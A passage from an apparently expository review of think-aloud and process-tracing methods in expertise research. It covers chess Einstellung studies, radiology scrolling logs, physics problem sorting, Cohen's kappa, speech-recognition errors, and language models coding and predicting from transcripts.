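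A related experiment measured how much the familiar solution, a smothered mate, impairs players of different strengths. With both solutions available, 50 percent of International Masters found the shorter one, compared with 18 percent of Masters and no Candidate Masters. With the smothered mate disabled, all three groups found it every time. Among weaker players given the disabled version, 63 percent of Class A players, 13 percent of Class B players and no Class C players solved it. Each stronger group, with both solutions available, did about as well as a group three standard deviations below it did on the disabled version, so Bilalić and colleagues estimated that the familiar solution lowered performance by three standard deviations of skill. Only two of the three comparisons support that figure, because Candidate Masters and Class C players both scored zero, and two groups that never succeed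 could still differ a great deal.

### When players move on from the first idea

Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, asked whether the effect depends on how good the familiar idea is. They gave 17 experts and 17 novices up to three minutes to choose White's best move in each of four positions, mixed with eight others to disguise the study's purpose. In all four, a familiar checkmate seemed possible in one corner of the board but didn't quite work, and the best move was elsewhere. The familiar move was good but not the best in one position, and a blunder in the other three.

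When the familiar move was good, eight of the 17 experts and eight of the 17 novices chose it. When it was a blunder, no expert chose it and most novices avoided it. Eye movements fitted these choices, as players who settled for the good familiar move kept looking at that move's corner of the board until the end, while the nine experts who found the best move gradually looked away. Both groups also gradually looked away when the familiar move was a blunder.

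Familiar ideas therefore seem most likely to block better ones when they work reasonably well. Sheridan and Reingold suggest that players keep searching when the familiar move is a blunder, but may feel that the problem is solved when it is good. The same could be true of the smothered mate, which wins the game, so a lack of motivation to keep searching may explain part of the earlier result. The evidence is thin because only one position had a good familiar move, and it always came before the three with blunders. The order, or something else about that position, could have made the difference.

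The experiment also shows that a single measure of gaze can be misleading. Across the four positions, experts spent 62 percent of their time looking at the corner with the familiar move and novices spent 63 percent, although the experts chose much better moves. But the experts looked at the corner more often and more briefly, averaging 27 looks of 2.4 seconds each, compared with 18 looks of 3.4 seconds for the novices.

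The players' own accounts help explain this pattern. One expert who found the best move said he wanted to use it to bring a knight into the attack, which would have given him a reason to keep checking the corner. Someone who can't let go of the familiar move also keeps looking there, so Sheridan and Reingold warn that we can't tell from the share of looking time whether a player is stuck or planning ahead.

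Even players who looked at the corner throughout and chose the same move had different reasons for choosing it. Of the 16 who chose the good familiar move, two experts and four novices thought it might lead to checkmate. The other ten knew or suspected that it wouldn't, but thought it would improve White's position. These groups could not have been distinguished by eye tracking. The players' explanations are also imperfect evidence, because they gave them after finishing all 12 positions, while looking at pictures with a dotted line around the important corner.

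Eye movements are most useful when recognition is too fast for speech. Experts first looked at the corner after an average of 0.4 seconds and novices after 0.7. *Expert vs. novice differences in the detection of relevant information* describes an earlier experiment in which experts looked more often than intermediate players at the pieces that mattered for the best move. The difference appeared within the first five fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot). An interviewer would struggle to learn this, because the expert may never have been aware of choosing where to look. But a fast look doesn't prove that a player considered a particular move. The familiar moves all put Black's king in check, and a chess player might look toward the king in any position.

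### Talking while scrolling

Radiologists can miss a second abnormality after finding a first. Bilalić and McLeod attribute this to the Einstellung effect, though Sheridan and Reingold note that its causes are controversial. Radiology is also well suited to recording speech and behavior together. A CT scan can consist of several hundred images, or slices, and because the radiologist has to scroll through them, the software can record which slice is on the screen at any moment.

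den Boer, van der Schaaf and colleagues (2018), in *Volumetric image interpretation in radiology*, had 20 trainee radiologists think aloud while they read four scans each. One recording was incomplete, which left 79 cases. The researchers divided the talk into 5,590 segments and matched almost all of them to what the trainee was doing with the scan at the time. They classed the talk as perception (finding and recognizing things), analysis (describing a finding and deciding whether it matters) or synthesis (combining findings into a diagnosis or advice).

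Perception made up 64 percent of the trainees' talk during long sweeps through more than half of a scan's slices. It made up 49 percent during short movements back and forth through less than a quarter of them, when there was more analysis and synthesis. This would fit trainees sweeping through a scan to find things and then going back and forth to examine them. The statistical tests treated thousands of remarks by 20 people as independent, so they probably make the pattern look more certain than it is.

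Scrolling alone would be a poor guide to a trainee's thinking. About half of the talk during short movements was still perception, so a researcher with only the log couldn't tell whether someone was searching for an abnormality or studying one they had found. The log recorded nothing when scrolling stopped for three seconds or more, but the talk during those gaps was mostly synthesis, and den Boer and colleagues suspect that trainees were often typing their diagnosis.

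Speech can be ambiguous too. A trainee who says "Let's go to bone setting" may be looking for a fracture or taking a closer look at one, and the researchers had to decide which from context. People may also say something a moment after they think it. By then they may have started scrolling differently, so the matching can pair a thought with the wrong movement.

Neither the log nor the radiologist's comments are enough to explain a missed tumor. The log can show that the right slice was on the screen, but not that the radiologist looked at the right part of it. If the radiologist never mentions the tumor, they may not have seen it, or they may have seen it and thought nothing of it. An eye tracker can help distinguish these cases. In earlier studies described by den Boer and colleagues, some errors occurred because the radiologist's eyes never rested on the abnormality, and others occurred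 even though they did. When the eyes did rest on it, the eye tracker can't show whether the radiologist took the tumor for normal tissue or noticed something odd and dismissed it, but a remark such as "probably just a vessel" would show that they noticed it.

Experienced radiologists may not make such remarks often. The researchers used trainees in their fourth to sixth year because people at that stage tend to say more than beginners or experienced radiologists. With more experienced radiologists, an evaluator would have fewer comments to explain the scrolling and would have to infer more of the reasoning from behavior alone.

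## How has expertise research validated process measures?

A recording of a radiologist at work can yield dozens of process measures, and many of them may have nothing to do with being good at radiology. Psychologists who study expertise have had to find out which measures do. Suppose a researcher believes that good auditors look at invoice numbers early, so she counts the minutes before an auditor thinking aloud first mentions them. She could check this measure in four ways:

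1. Do skilled auditors mention the numbers sooner than beginners?
2. Do the auditors who mention them sooner find more fraud?
3. Does an eye tracker show auditors looking at the numbers when they talk about them?
4. Would a computer program that followed the steps in the think-alouds find the same frauds?

A measure can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a measure might separate experienced auditors from beginners only because the experienced auditors talk faster, which shows nothing about how either group audits. The first test also works only if the researcher already knows who is skilled.

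### Choosing the experts

Researchers used to pick experts by their experience, typically ten years or more, or by asking colleagues to name the best people in the field. But experience predicted measured performance poorly. *Deliberate practice and acquisition of expert performance* recounts how Ericsson and Smith therefore proposed studying reproducibly superior performance rather than people reputed to be experts. In this expert-performance approach, researchers first find something that certain people reliably do better than others, then design a standard task that reproduces the difference in a laboratory, and only then investigate how those people do it. In *Protocol Analysis and Expert Thought*, Ericsson applies the approach to think-alouds, which he collects while experts perform tasks that represent their skill.

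To apply the approach to auditing, a researcher could collect old files, some of which later turned out to contain fraud, and give the same files to every auditor. The experts would be those who caught the most frauds with the fewest false alarms, regardless of seniority. The choice of files matters as much as the scores, because a quiz on accounting rules would be easier to mark, but the auditor who did best on it might do badly with a disorganized set of invoices.

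Chess suits this approach unusually well because a player's rating comes from results against other players, and choosing a move in an unfamiliar position is part of every game. Few professions have such a clear measure of skill, which is one reason so much of the evidence about expert thinking comes from chess.

### Do experts and novices differ?

In his think-aloud study of chess players, published in 1946, Adriaan de Groot found that the recordings were surprisingly similar across skill levels. Grandmasters chose better moves than considerably weaker players, decided sooner and understood the position faster, but they did not examine many more positions or look much further ahead. The amount and depth of search, the two measures most people would have thought of first, did not separate the groups.

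In *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, Gobet (1998) repeated de Groot's experiment with one of the original positions and 48 Swiss players, 12 at each of four skill levels. The table gives the averages from their think-alouds. In chess, "Expert" is the grade just below Master.

| | Masters | Experts | Class A | Class B | Reliable difference between levels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different first moves considered | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 4.8 | Yes |
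| Positions mentioned in the search | 58.0 | 58.3 | 56.8 | 33.9 | No |
| Average depth of search, counting each side's moves | 5.0 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 2.9 | Yes |
| Minutes spent getting oriented | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | Yes |

Masters looked somewhat further ahead than weaker players after all, though the only reliable difference in depth was between Masters and Class B players. De Groot could easily have missed a difference of this size, because he mostly compared grandmasters with Experts and had very few recordings of anyone weaker. Masters considered half as many first moves as Class A players, and this selectivity is the clearest sign of skill in the table. It fits the theory that strong players recognize familiar patterns and so think of a few good moves without having to examine the rest.

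The position also limits what these results show. Gobet suspects it was too easy for Masters, who could see that White was winning without looking more than nine moves ahead (again counting both sides). When Campitelli and Gobet used complex positions, stronger players searched much more, faster and deeper than weaker ones, and strong masters' figures were sometimes ten times higher than in earlier studies. In *Expertise in complex decision making*, Connors, Burns and Campitelli (2011) had 22 players, including six grandmasters, think aloud about two positions. The grandmasters and International Masters searched faster than the others, but the results still supported de Groot's overall conclusion that recognition matters more than search. Depth of search therefore seems to measure skill well in some positions and poorly in others, probably because strong players search only as far as they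 need to.

A memory test separates chess players by skill much more sharply. Extending an experiment by de Groot, Chase and Simon (1973) showed a master, a strong amateur and a beginner a position from a real game for five seconds, then asked them to rebuild it from memory. The master placed far more pieces correctly, but lost this advantage when the pieces were arranged at random. This suggests that the advantage came from knowing patterns that occur in real games, since an exceptional general memory would have helped with both kinds of position.

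A 1996 review by Gobet and Simon, quoted in Mind Hacks' *Expertise vs Randomness* (2007), found that strong players generally keep a small advantage even with random positions. Many accounts of the experiment say incorrectly that the advantage disappears completely. *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* found the same small advantage outside chess. A random board contains no large, meaningful structures for an expert to recognize, but a few pieces can land in a familiar arrangement by chance. The remaining advantage therefore suggests that experts also know many small patterns.

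In one sample of 25 chess players described by Gobet, rating accounted for 72.3 percent of the variation in how much of a real position they could recall. Among the players in Gobet's own sample, rating accounted for only 29.2 percent of the variation in the quality of the moves they chose. So the memory test distinguishes strong players from weak ones much better than a single chess problem does, even though players don't need to reconstruct positions to win games. The test is useful for estimating what players know, but it reveals little about how they use that knowledge to choose a move.

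### Sorting physics problems

The best-known comparison outside chess has a similar limitation. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) gave 24 textbook mechanics problems to eight advanced PhD students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a mechanics course. The participants grouped the problems by how they would solve them, without using pencil or paper.

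The number of categories did not distinguish the PhD students, who made 8.4 on average, from the undergraduates, who made 8.6. Both groups largely repeated their own sorting when asked to do it again. The PhD students took longer the first time, 18 minutes compared with 12. The groups differed in which problems they put together. All eight undergraduates paired two problems about rotating disks, and seven paired two about blocks on inclined planes. Six of the eight PhD students paired problems that looked quite different but could both be solved using conservation of energy.

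Chi and colleagues had picked out these pairs after seeing the results, so they tested their interpretation with 20 new problems that varied the objects and the physical principle separately. Two of the problems described the same situation and differed only in the question asked. One novice sorted the problems entirely by surface features, such as springs and inclined planes. A professor put all but one of them under the principle the researchers expected, although he had already spent some time thinking about how to solve them. A fourth-year physics student grouped the problems by principle but then divided those groups by object, with separate groups for different kinds of force problem.

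Later work found a less clear-cut contrast between experts and novices. Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre found in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices* that experts mostly judged problems by their underlying structure, but that surface similarities clearly hurt their judgments too. In *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, Mason and Singh gave a similar task, including some of the original problems, to three whole classes and reported findings that contrast with those of Chi and colleagues. A large class contains people at many stages of learning, so Chi and colleagues' sample of eight undergraduates may have made beginners look more alike than they are.

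Even if experts and novices always sorted problems differently, psychologists would still have to explain why. The usual explanation is that novices organize their knowledge of physics around objects. Savelsbergh, de Jong and Ferguson-Hessler (2011), in *Choosing the right solution approach*, point out that novices may know the right problem types but not understand a particular problem well enough to see which type it is. Both explanations predict the same card sorts. A teacher would want to know which is right, because the first calls for teaching the categories and the second for practice at reading problems.

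### When the middle group says the most

Comparing only beginners with experts also assumes that if experts do more of something, people do steadily more of it as they improve. Medicine provides the standard counterexample. In a typical experiment, doctors and medical students read a description of a patient, write down everything they remember, give a diagnosis and explain what is going wrong in the patient's body. Diagnoses generally get more accurate with experience, but advanced students often remember more of the case than experienced doctors do and write longer, more detailed explanations. Psychologists call this the intermediate effect.

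Here is an invented explanation from an advanced student:

> Bacteria got into the blood from the infected needle. The immune system reacts, which raises the temperature. The blood vessels widen, so the blood pressure drops and the heart speeds up to compensate.

And here is one from an experienced doctor:

> Sepsis from the needle.

The psychologists Henk Schmidt and Henny Boshuizen explain the effect by proposing that doctors gradually pack chains of detail like the student's into single concepts. The doctor who writes "sepsis" could still go through the steps if the case were odd, but normally has no reason to. The doctor also needs fewer details to recognize the illness, and so remembers fewer afterwards.

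A longer account therefore doesn't indicate greater skill. A student who still needs every step may write more than the doctor who trained them, and an evaluator who gives a point for each correct statement would rank the student higher. A first-year student who knows almost nothing will also write very little, so a short account doesn't indicate skill either.

In chess, the amount of search also rises with skill and then falls. In the Swiss sample, Class A players considered more first moves than either Masters or Class B players. A Class A player also worked out the longest line of play, which was 23 moves deep. Gobet suggests that this player could not judge the positions he was imagining, so he kept going until he reached one simple enough to understand. Gobet also describes a study by Saariluoma that used tactical positions, in which players rated about 2200 searched 52 positions on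 average, while International Masters and grandmasters searched 23.

Studies with only two groups can't detect this pattern. Zeng and Tao (2026), in *Cognitive processes of scientific problem-solving while using simulations*, had 12 science teachers and 12 middle school pupils think aloud while using computer simulations to answer questions about topics such as soil and braking cars. The researchers coded 739 mental activities for the teachers and 394 for the pupils, and take this as a sign of greater cognitive engagement. Some of the differences are persuasive. The teachers ran 108 deliberate experiments and the pupils six, for instance. But a group of student teachers might have produced even more activities than their teachers did. Zeng and Tao also chose their experts by degree and years of teaching rather than by measured results, and adults may simply be more willing than children to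 talk to a researcher. (The teachers expressed confusion 30 times and the pupils four times, so even "being confused" looks like a mark of expertise on this evidence.)

### Can a trace predict what someone will do?

Comparing groups uses only two or three levels of skill, so a stricter test is whether differences between individual traces predict how well each person does. Gobet scored every player's chosen move from 0 for a losing move to 5 for a winning one, then looked for the measures that best predicted the score and ended up with three: total time, average depth of search, and how often a player went straight back to the same first move. Each extra move of average depth went with a score about 0.3 points higher. Together the three measures accounted for 35.1 percent of the variation in the scores, compared with 29.2 percent for the players' ratings.

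About a quarter of an hour of talk predicted the move slightly better than a rating based on a player's past results, but the comparison favors the talk. Gobet used a statistical procedure to pick the best three measures from a longer list and tested them on the same 48 players, so the formula would probably predict less accurately for new players. Ratings are also bound to predict a single move badly, since a strong player can have an off moment and a weak one can guess right. After Gobet allowed for the amount and depth of search, rating still accounted for 17.6 percent of the variation. Strong players were therefore doing something useful that these measures of search did not capture, which Gobet thinks was probably recognizing patterns.

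Language models allow much larger predictive tests, because nobody has to code the transcripts by hand. *Rethinking Think-Aloud in the Age of Language Models* used 44,038 think-aloud transcripts, each paired with a choice between gambles. Language models that analyzed the transcripts predicted the choices better than classic cognitive models and neural networks did. They also needed only a few examples to generalize from one person to another, which suggests that people talk about such choices in similar ways.

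The same research group had described a similar experiment in more detail in *Evaluating Predictive Performance and Learning Efficiency of Large Language Models* (Xie, Xiong and Wilson, 2024). They asked 72 undergraduates to think aloud about 19 choices like one between a certain $3,000 and an 80 percent chance of $4,000. GPT-4 predicted 83.0 percent of the choices correctly when given each gamble and its transcript, but only 51.1 percent, about chance, without the transcripts.

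However, the participants spoke before they pressed the button. Someone might say, "Eighty percent is pretty good, but I'd kick myself if I lost. I'll take the three thousand." Anyone who reads this statement can predict the choice without a theory of how people decide. Xie and colleagues do not describe removing such statements, and the traditional models were not given them. The comparison shows that transcripts contain information about choices, but it is much weaker evidence that they describe the thinking behind those choices.

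The participants weren't selected for expertise either. They were undergraduates in the smaller experiment, and Xie and colleagues mention no test of skill for the 468 people in a larger one. It isn't obvious what an expert in these choices would be, because someone who prefers a guaranteed $3,000 is not making a mistake. The results therefore support think-alouds as a record of how ordinary people arrive at a preference, which is quite different from how a specialist reaches a correct diagnosis.

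Even if people's stated reasons perfectly predicted their choices, those reasons might not have caused them. In Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment, shoppers chose among four identical pairs. If a shopper had said, "This last pair feels softer," anyone could have predicted that she would pick it, even though it couldn't really have been softer. People who decide at once and then look for a reason will also give reasons that match their choices.

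This also limits what a more recent result can show. In *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports* (2026), a language model searched what people wrote about choices between lotteries for predefined reasons. The reasons it found agreed with the actual choices in 95 percent of trials. This is good evidence that the model read the reports correctly, but invented reasons would presumably agree with the choices about as often. A more informative finding is that the reasons depended more on the structure of the lotteries than on who was choosing. If people mention the size of a prize only when the prizes differ a lot, for example, their reports at least reflect a real feature of the problem, whether or not it caused the choice.

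### Agreement with a second source

Researchers can also compare what people say with evidence that doesn't depend on their reports. Eye movements provided such evidence about the chess players who believed they were looking for a shorter checkmate. A person's pattern of choices can also provide it. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues had people choose between options such as homes or movies and then report how they had chosen. The researchers inferred from the choices which process each person had probably used, and compared it with the report. Accuracy varied a good deal, but many people were highly accurate, more so than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. This result is more favorable to self-knowledge than the stocking experiment, though someone can know how much they care about having a garden without knowing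 the order in which they considered the garden and the rent.

The second source can also be an instruction. *Decoding Latent Decision Strategies from Think-Aloud Protocols* used intertemporal choices, which are choices between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, such as $50 today or $80 in three months. One strategy is to judge each option as a whole, first how good $50 today would be, then $80 in three months. Another is to compare the options one attribute at a time, noting that the second pays $30 more but takes three months longer. Both strategies can lead to the same choice.

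Three language models rated what people said about each choice for signs of the two strategies. In the first experiment, people chose freely, and the ratings showed differences between people that also appeared when the researchers fitted mathematical models to their choices. In the second, the researchers told people how to choose, and the ratings shifted with the instructions. Because every choice is rated, the ratings can show a person switching strategies halfway through, which an average would hide.

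Telling participants which strategy to use is about as close as this research gets to knowing in advance how they will decide. But people told to compare the amounts will also talk about comparing them, whether or not they decide that way. The agreement with the mathematical models helps address this problem, since those models use people's choices rather than what they said. Like the gamblers, these participants were not selected for expertise, and the task has no expert answer.

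Researchers sometimes do the reverse and use think-alouds to check what a test score means. Byrd, Joseph and colleagues (2023) did this in *Tell Us What You Really Think* with a test of reflection made up of trick questions. One question is what place you are in after passing the runner in second place. "First" comes quickly to mind, but the answer is second. Psychologists usually assume that people who answer correctly stopped to reflect and that people who say "first" did not. In two studies with 201 participants, the think-aloud recordings usually fitted this assumption, but between 19 and 31 percent of answers did not.

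In the first study, the raters judged each recording before they knew the final answer, so the answer could not influence them. But they agreed only moderately about whether a person had reconsidered (0.59) or given a reason (0.43), where 1 is perfect agreement. When a recording and a score conflict, it isn't clear which to believe. Someone who immediately says "second" without explanation may have reflected silently or not at all.

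### Turning a trace into a program

Unlike the other methods, a working program tests whether the steps in a trace are enough to do the task. Newell and Simon built their simulations to test this. A program stops at a missing step that a person reading the think-aloud would fill in without noticing.

Chi and colleagues asked two experts and two novices to say everything they could about problems involving an inclined plane, then rewrote the answers as rules that a program could follow, of the form "if this is true, then do that." The experts' rules led to methods, such as adding up all the forces and setting the total to zero. The novices' rules led at best to goals such as "find mass," and one novice had several rules with no action at all. He knew that the angle and the friction mattered, but a program with only his rules could not have acted on either. The two kinds of answer look much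 more alike as text, because this novice also mentioned conservation of energy, though as a feature of the situation, while the experts mentioned it as something to use.

A program that succeeds at a task may not do it the way a human does. Chess computers can win by examining enormous numbers of positions, whereas de Groot's grandmasters seldom considered more than a hundred. A simulation of a chess player therefore has to reproduce the player's process measures, including the odd features of those measures, as well as the moves. Gobet suggests that a theory he developed with Simon might explain why search rises and then falls with skill. The theory holds that players store familiar positions as templates, which are patterns with slots for the details that vary. Players first learn which moves go with each template, which lets them search faster and deeper. Later they learn how good each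 type of position is, so they can stop searching sooner. This explanation was still a sketch, because Gobet and Simon had developed the theory mainly to explain memory experiments like the one with the five-second glimpse.

Language models can now write the programs too. In *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, a language model wrote small programs to predict each of 72 people's choices between gambles, repeatedly trying to improve on its best attempt. It wrote one set of programs after seeing only the person's choices, and another after also seeing their think-alouds. The researchers tested each program on ten gambles that the language model had not seen.

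This avoids the main weakness of the earlier predictions, because a program has to predict the new choices from the odds and prizes alone and can't rely on a participant announcing the answer. The programs written with the help of think-alouds still predicted better on average, and did so for 59.7 percent of the participants. The improvement is modest, but it suggests that what people said about some gambles contained information about how they would choose between others.

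The think-alouds also seemed to change the kind of program the search found. For 69.4 percent of participants, the best program with think-alouds belonged to a different family from the best one without. Many moved from programs that work out the value of each gamble and directly compare the two to programs that first transform and combine the gains, losses and chances within each gamble. The researchers conclude that think-alouds can reveal mechanisms that choices alone can't. But a language model that writes programs by trial and error may well produce a different family on each try, even from the same data. The researchers ran every search ten times and report only the best program from each set of ten, so we don't know how often two searches without think-alouds would have produced different families.

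## How is speech turned into data that can be compared?

A language model can predict a gambler's choice directly from a transcript, but Xie and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell what in the transcript makes this possible. To compare the reasoning of two people, or of a person and a model, researchers need a more explicit record of it, such as a list of steps. To produce one, they transcribe the recording, cut the text into segments, give each segment a code, check that a second coder would choose the same codes, and arrange the results in a sequence or a graph. Every stage involves assumptions about thinking, and these are easy to miss when software does the work.

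### From sound to text

Transcribers have to decide what counts as thinking, because an "um" may be noise or may mark the moment when someone got stuck. Speech recognition software often leaves hesitations out to make the text easier to read. McGuire (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English*, tested five systems on stories told by 22 non-native speakers. Even when set to keep hesitations, OpenAI's Whisper kept only 64 of 157 fillers such as "um" and 25 of 40 repetitions. Another system kept 152 fillers and 32 repetitions, so how hesitant people seem in a transcript depends partly on the software.

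Whisper can also add words that nobody spoke. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) gave it about 300,000 clips without speech, and it produced text for 40 percent of them. A quarter of these outputs were "thank you," which is easy to spot in the middle of a math problem. About one in 200 was "I'm not sure what I'm doing here," which a coder would probably take as a sign of confusion.

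Invented text like this is much rarer in ordinary recordings. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a rate of about 1 percent of transcriptions, and a higher rate for recordings with long pauses, which are common in think-alouds. In tests by Barański and colleagues, removing the silences before transcription almost eliminated the problem, but researchers who want to study the pauses then have to record them separately. Xie and colleagues had research assistants check Whisper's transcripts.

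In a comparison with a model, these errors affect only the human data, because the model's chain of thought is already text. Li and colleagues, for example, automatically transcribed their think-alouds. If the software drops hesitations and false starts, people's reasoning will look tidier than it was, and more like a model's.

### Segments and codes

The usual advice is to cut a transcript where the speaker pauses and the grammar allows a break. *The Think Aloud Method* (van Someren, Barnard and Sandberg, 1994) sets this out in detail. People generally agree on where to cut if they listen to the recording, but less reliably if they have only the text.

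The size of the units a coder counts affects the results. In a study by Ronald Hamel that van Someren and colleagues describe, an architect considers putting a water tub in a playground. Over 14 segments, he has the idea, thinks about what children would find handy, sketches the tub and imagines the children getting soaked. He evaluates the tub in five of the 14 segments, or 36 percent. Those five segments form one continuous thought, so if the coder groups segments into episodes, evaluation is one episode out of four, or 25 percent. Grouping keeps a wordy speaker from seeming to do more thinking, but the coder needs a theory of what counts as one step.

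A coding scheme lists the kinds of steps a researcher expects and the words that would indicate each one. Van Someren and colleagues derive theirs from a model of how people do the task and a theory of which steps people will say aloud. Their model of how students solve arithmetic problems includes guessing, so the scheme has a code for remarks like "Maybe it is 15." But the researchers don't expect students to name the type of problem they have recognized, because the thought passes quickly and has no everyday name, so its absence from a transcript is not evidence against the model. Coders shouldn't force remarks that fit none of the codes into the nearest category, because those remarks are evidence against the model.

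Context can also bias coders. A coder who has just read a student's string of errors will probably code "the answer is 15" as another guess, but code the same words from a methodical student as the result of a calculation. If the researcher then reports that confused students guess more, the coder's expectations have produced part of the finding. Van Someren and colleagues suggest giving coders shuffled fragments, but concede that some remarks make no sense out of context.

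### Measuring agreement

Suppose two coders label 20 remarks from a math puzzle as either calculating or planning.

| | Coder B: calculating | Coder B: planning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: calculating | 14 | 2 | 16 |
| Coder A: planning | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 15 | 5 | 20 |

They agree on 17 of the 20 remarks, or 85 percent. But both of them use "calculating" most of the time, so they would often agree even if they handed out their labels at random. By chance, they would both choose "calculating" for 60 percent of remarks (16/20 × 15/20) and both choose "planning" for 5 percent (4/20 × 5/20), which makes 65 percent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

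kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

kappa = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.57

The coders achieved 57 percent of the possible improvement over chance, a kappa of 0.57. Van Someren and colleagues advise revising a coding scheme if kappa is below 0.70, so this one would need revision. But if the coders had used the two labels about equally often, chance agreement would have been 50 percent, and the same 85 percent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70.

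In a more extreme example from van Someren and colleagues, two coders agree on 99 of 100 segments but kappa is zero, because one coder uses the same label every time and the other uses a different one only once. *Measuring agreement among several raters* discusses this "kappa paradox" of high agreement and low kappa. Van Someren and colleagues recommend reporting both figures. Kappa also depends on the number of categories, and according to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, researchers can't reliably compare its values across studies.

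High agreement doesn't make the codes right, either. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* distinguishes reliability, which is agreement between raters, from validity, which is a rater's agreement with a gold standard. Thoughts have no gold standard, so two coders can agree perfectly and both be wrong.

Kappa also requires both coders to label the same segments. If they divide the transcript differently or draw it as a graph, they need another measure.

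### Nearly 5,000 games of 24

In *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (2025), Wurgaft, Prystawski and colleagues automated most of this pipeline for what they believe is the largest think-aloud experiment ever run. They used the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing to make 24. They assigned 640 people to think aloud and 60 to a control group that had no such instruction. Each person had up to three minutes for each of ten problems. Participants were members of the public, not experts.

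Software checked every 20 seconds that people in the think-aloud group were talking and reminded them if they weren't. Even so, 1,240 of the 6,400 trials contained nothing relevant to the task. Removing these trials, along with some smaller exclusions, left 4,947 trials from 541 people, so the graphs describe only the people who talked enough.

Whisper transcribed the recordings, and a language model turned each transcript into a graph. Each node, or point, in the graph is a state of the game, meaning the set of numbers still available. Each edge, or line, is a move from one state to another, such as adding two of the numbers. An edge that runs backward from 24 represents a subgoal, such as looking for 3 × 8. This format assumes that people play by searching through possible moves, so the graph leaves out remarks that don't fit, such as "There has to be some multiplication here."

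The software also checked each graph and prompted the language model to fix mistakes, including moves that led to the wrong number. This check catches errors made in coding the speech, but it would presumably also flag an accurate record of a player's own arithmetic error, such as thinking that six times eight is 56.

People in the think-aloud group solved 49 percent of the problems, compared with 53 percent for the control group on the same problems (p = .067). The difference may be due to chance, but with only 60 people in the control group, the experiment can't rule out that thinking aloud slightly lowers accuracy. Those who thought aloud also took reliably longer, averaging 125.1 seconds compared with 117.7. Both results are roughly in line with the 2011 meta-analysis.

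Wurgaft and colleagues also tested whether thinking aloud changed which problems people found hard. Success rates on each problem correlated at .83 between random halves of the think-aloud group and at .79 between the think-aloud and control groups. The difference was not significant, so thinking aloud apparently had no such effect. This is better evidence than a similar average score, but the control group left no transcripts, so the researchers couldn't compare the two groups' reasoning steps.

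Two of the researchers drew graphs for 50 trials by hand, which took each of them about eight hours. Seven language models coded the same trials, and all of them agreed with the humans significantly less than the humans agreed with each other. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came fairly close to the human level of agreement and coded the whole dataset in under two hours for $74. Coding it by hand at the same pace would have taken 816 hours. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

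Some of the findings probably don't depend much on the coder. People solved only 20 percent of the problems that required division, compared with 59 percent of the others, and anyone can calculate these figures from the answers alone. But one conclusion about how people reason did depend on which model coded the transcripts. In Claude's graphs, players did better when they set one subgoal than when they set none (65 percent compared with 53), and this pattern was weaker or not significant when either of two other models did the coding. Those models made more errors, which is a reason to prefer Claude's graphs.

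### One game, two graphs

Here is an invented player with the numbers 2, 5, 6 and 8:

> Six eights, forty-eight... half... no, there's the five. Um. Eight threes. Six take away five, one... and two, three. Yes.

Two coders turn this into moves between states.

| Words | Coder A | Coder B |
|---|---|---|
| "Six eights, forty-eight" | 2, 5, 6, 8 → 2, 5, 48 | Same |
| "half... no, there's the five" | 2, 5, 48 → 5, 24 | No move |
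| "Eight threes" | Subgoal: 24 → 3, 8 | No move |
| "Six take away five, one" | 2, 5, 6, 8 → 1, 2, 8 | Same |
| "and two, three" | 1, 2, 8 → 3, 8 | Same |
| "Yes" | 3, 8 → 24 | Same |

Coder A thinks that the player halved 48 to get 24 and then noticed the unused 5. Coder B won't record a calculation whose result the player never stated, and treats "Eight threes" as a stray remark. Neither coder heard the final multiplication, but both could add it because the human coders and language models in this study saw the player's submitted answer. Seeing the answer makes the graphs more complete, but a graph that leads to the right answer is then not independent evidence that the player's words led there.

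The edit distance between two graphs is the smallest number of changes that turns one into the other. Coder A's graph has six states and six moves, and Coder B's has five states and four moves. To match A's graph, B has to add one state (5, 24) and two moves, which makes three changes. Wurgaft and colleagues divide this number by the larger number of states plus the larger number of moves:

normalized distance = 3 / (6 + 6) = 0.25

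A distance of zero would mean identical graphs. The coders agree about the route to the solution and disagree only about the abandoned attempt and the subgoal. A researcher couldn't have worked out those two parts from the answer, so the distance of 0.25 may understate how much the disagreement matters.

### Matching two traces

Researchers can use the same kinds of measure to compare two people, or a person and a model. Each measure can give a high score to traces that are not really alike.

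| Measure | What counts as a match | What it can reward wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Shared codes | Both traces contain the same kinds of step | Long traces, which pick up more codes, and the right kind of step applied to the wrong thing |
| Order of steps | The same kinds of step follow one another | A routine such as "calculate, then check," even if the calculation is irrelevant |
| Graph distance | The traces share states and moves | Many shared dead ends, which can outweigh a missing key step |
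| Text similarity | The wording or topic is similar | Sentences on the same topic that contradict each other |

Suppose a second player solves the same problem by subtracting 5 from 8 to get 3, adding 6 and 2 to get 8, and multiplying the results. The first player also used a subtraction, an addition and a multiplication, in that order, so the two solutions have identical codes in the same sequence. Li and colleagues' scheme has 28 kinds of element, which allows finer distinctions, but it also wouldn't capture a difference that lies only in the numbers.

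The graphs of the two solutions differ in one state, since the first goes through 1, 2, 8 and the second through 2, 3, 6. The distance between them depends on whether relabeling a state counts as one change. If it does, the distance is 1/7, or 0.14. But Wurgaft and colleagues specify that only identical states can match. Taken literally, this means removing one state and its two moves, then adding another state and its two moves, for a distance of 6/7, or 0.86.

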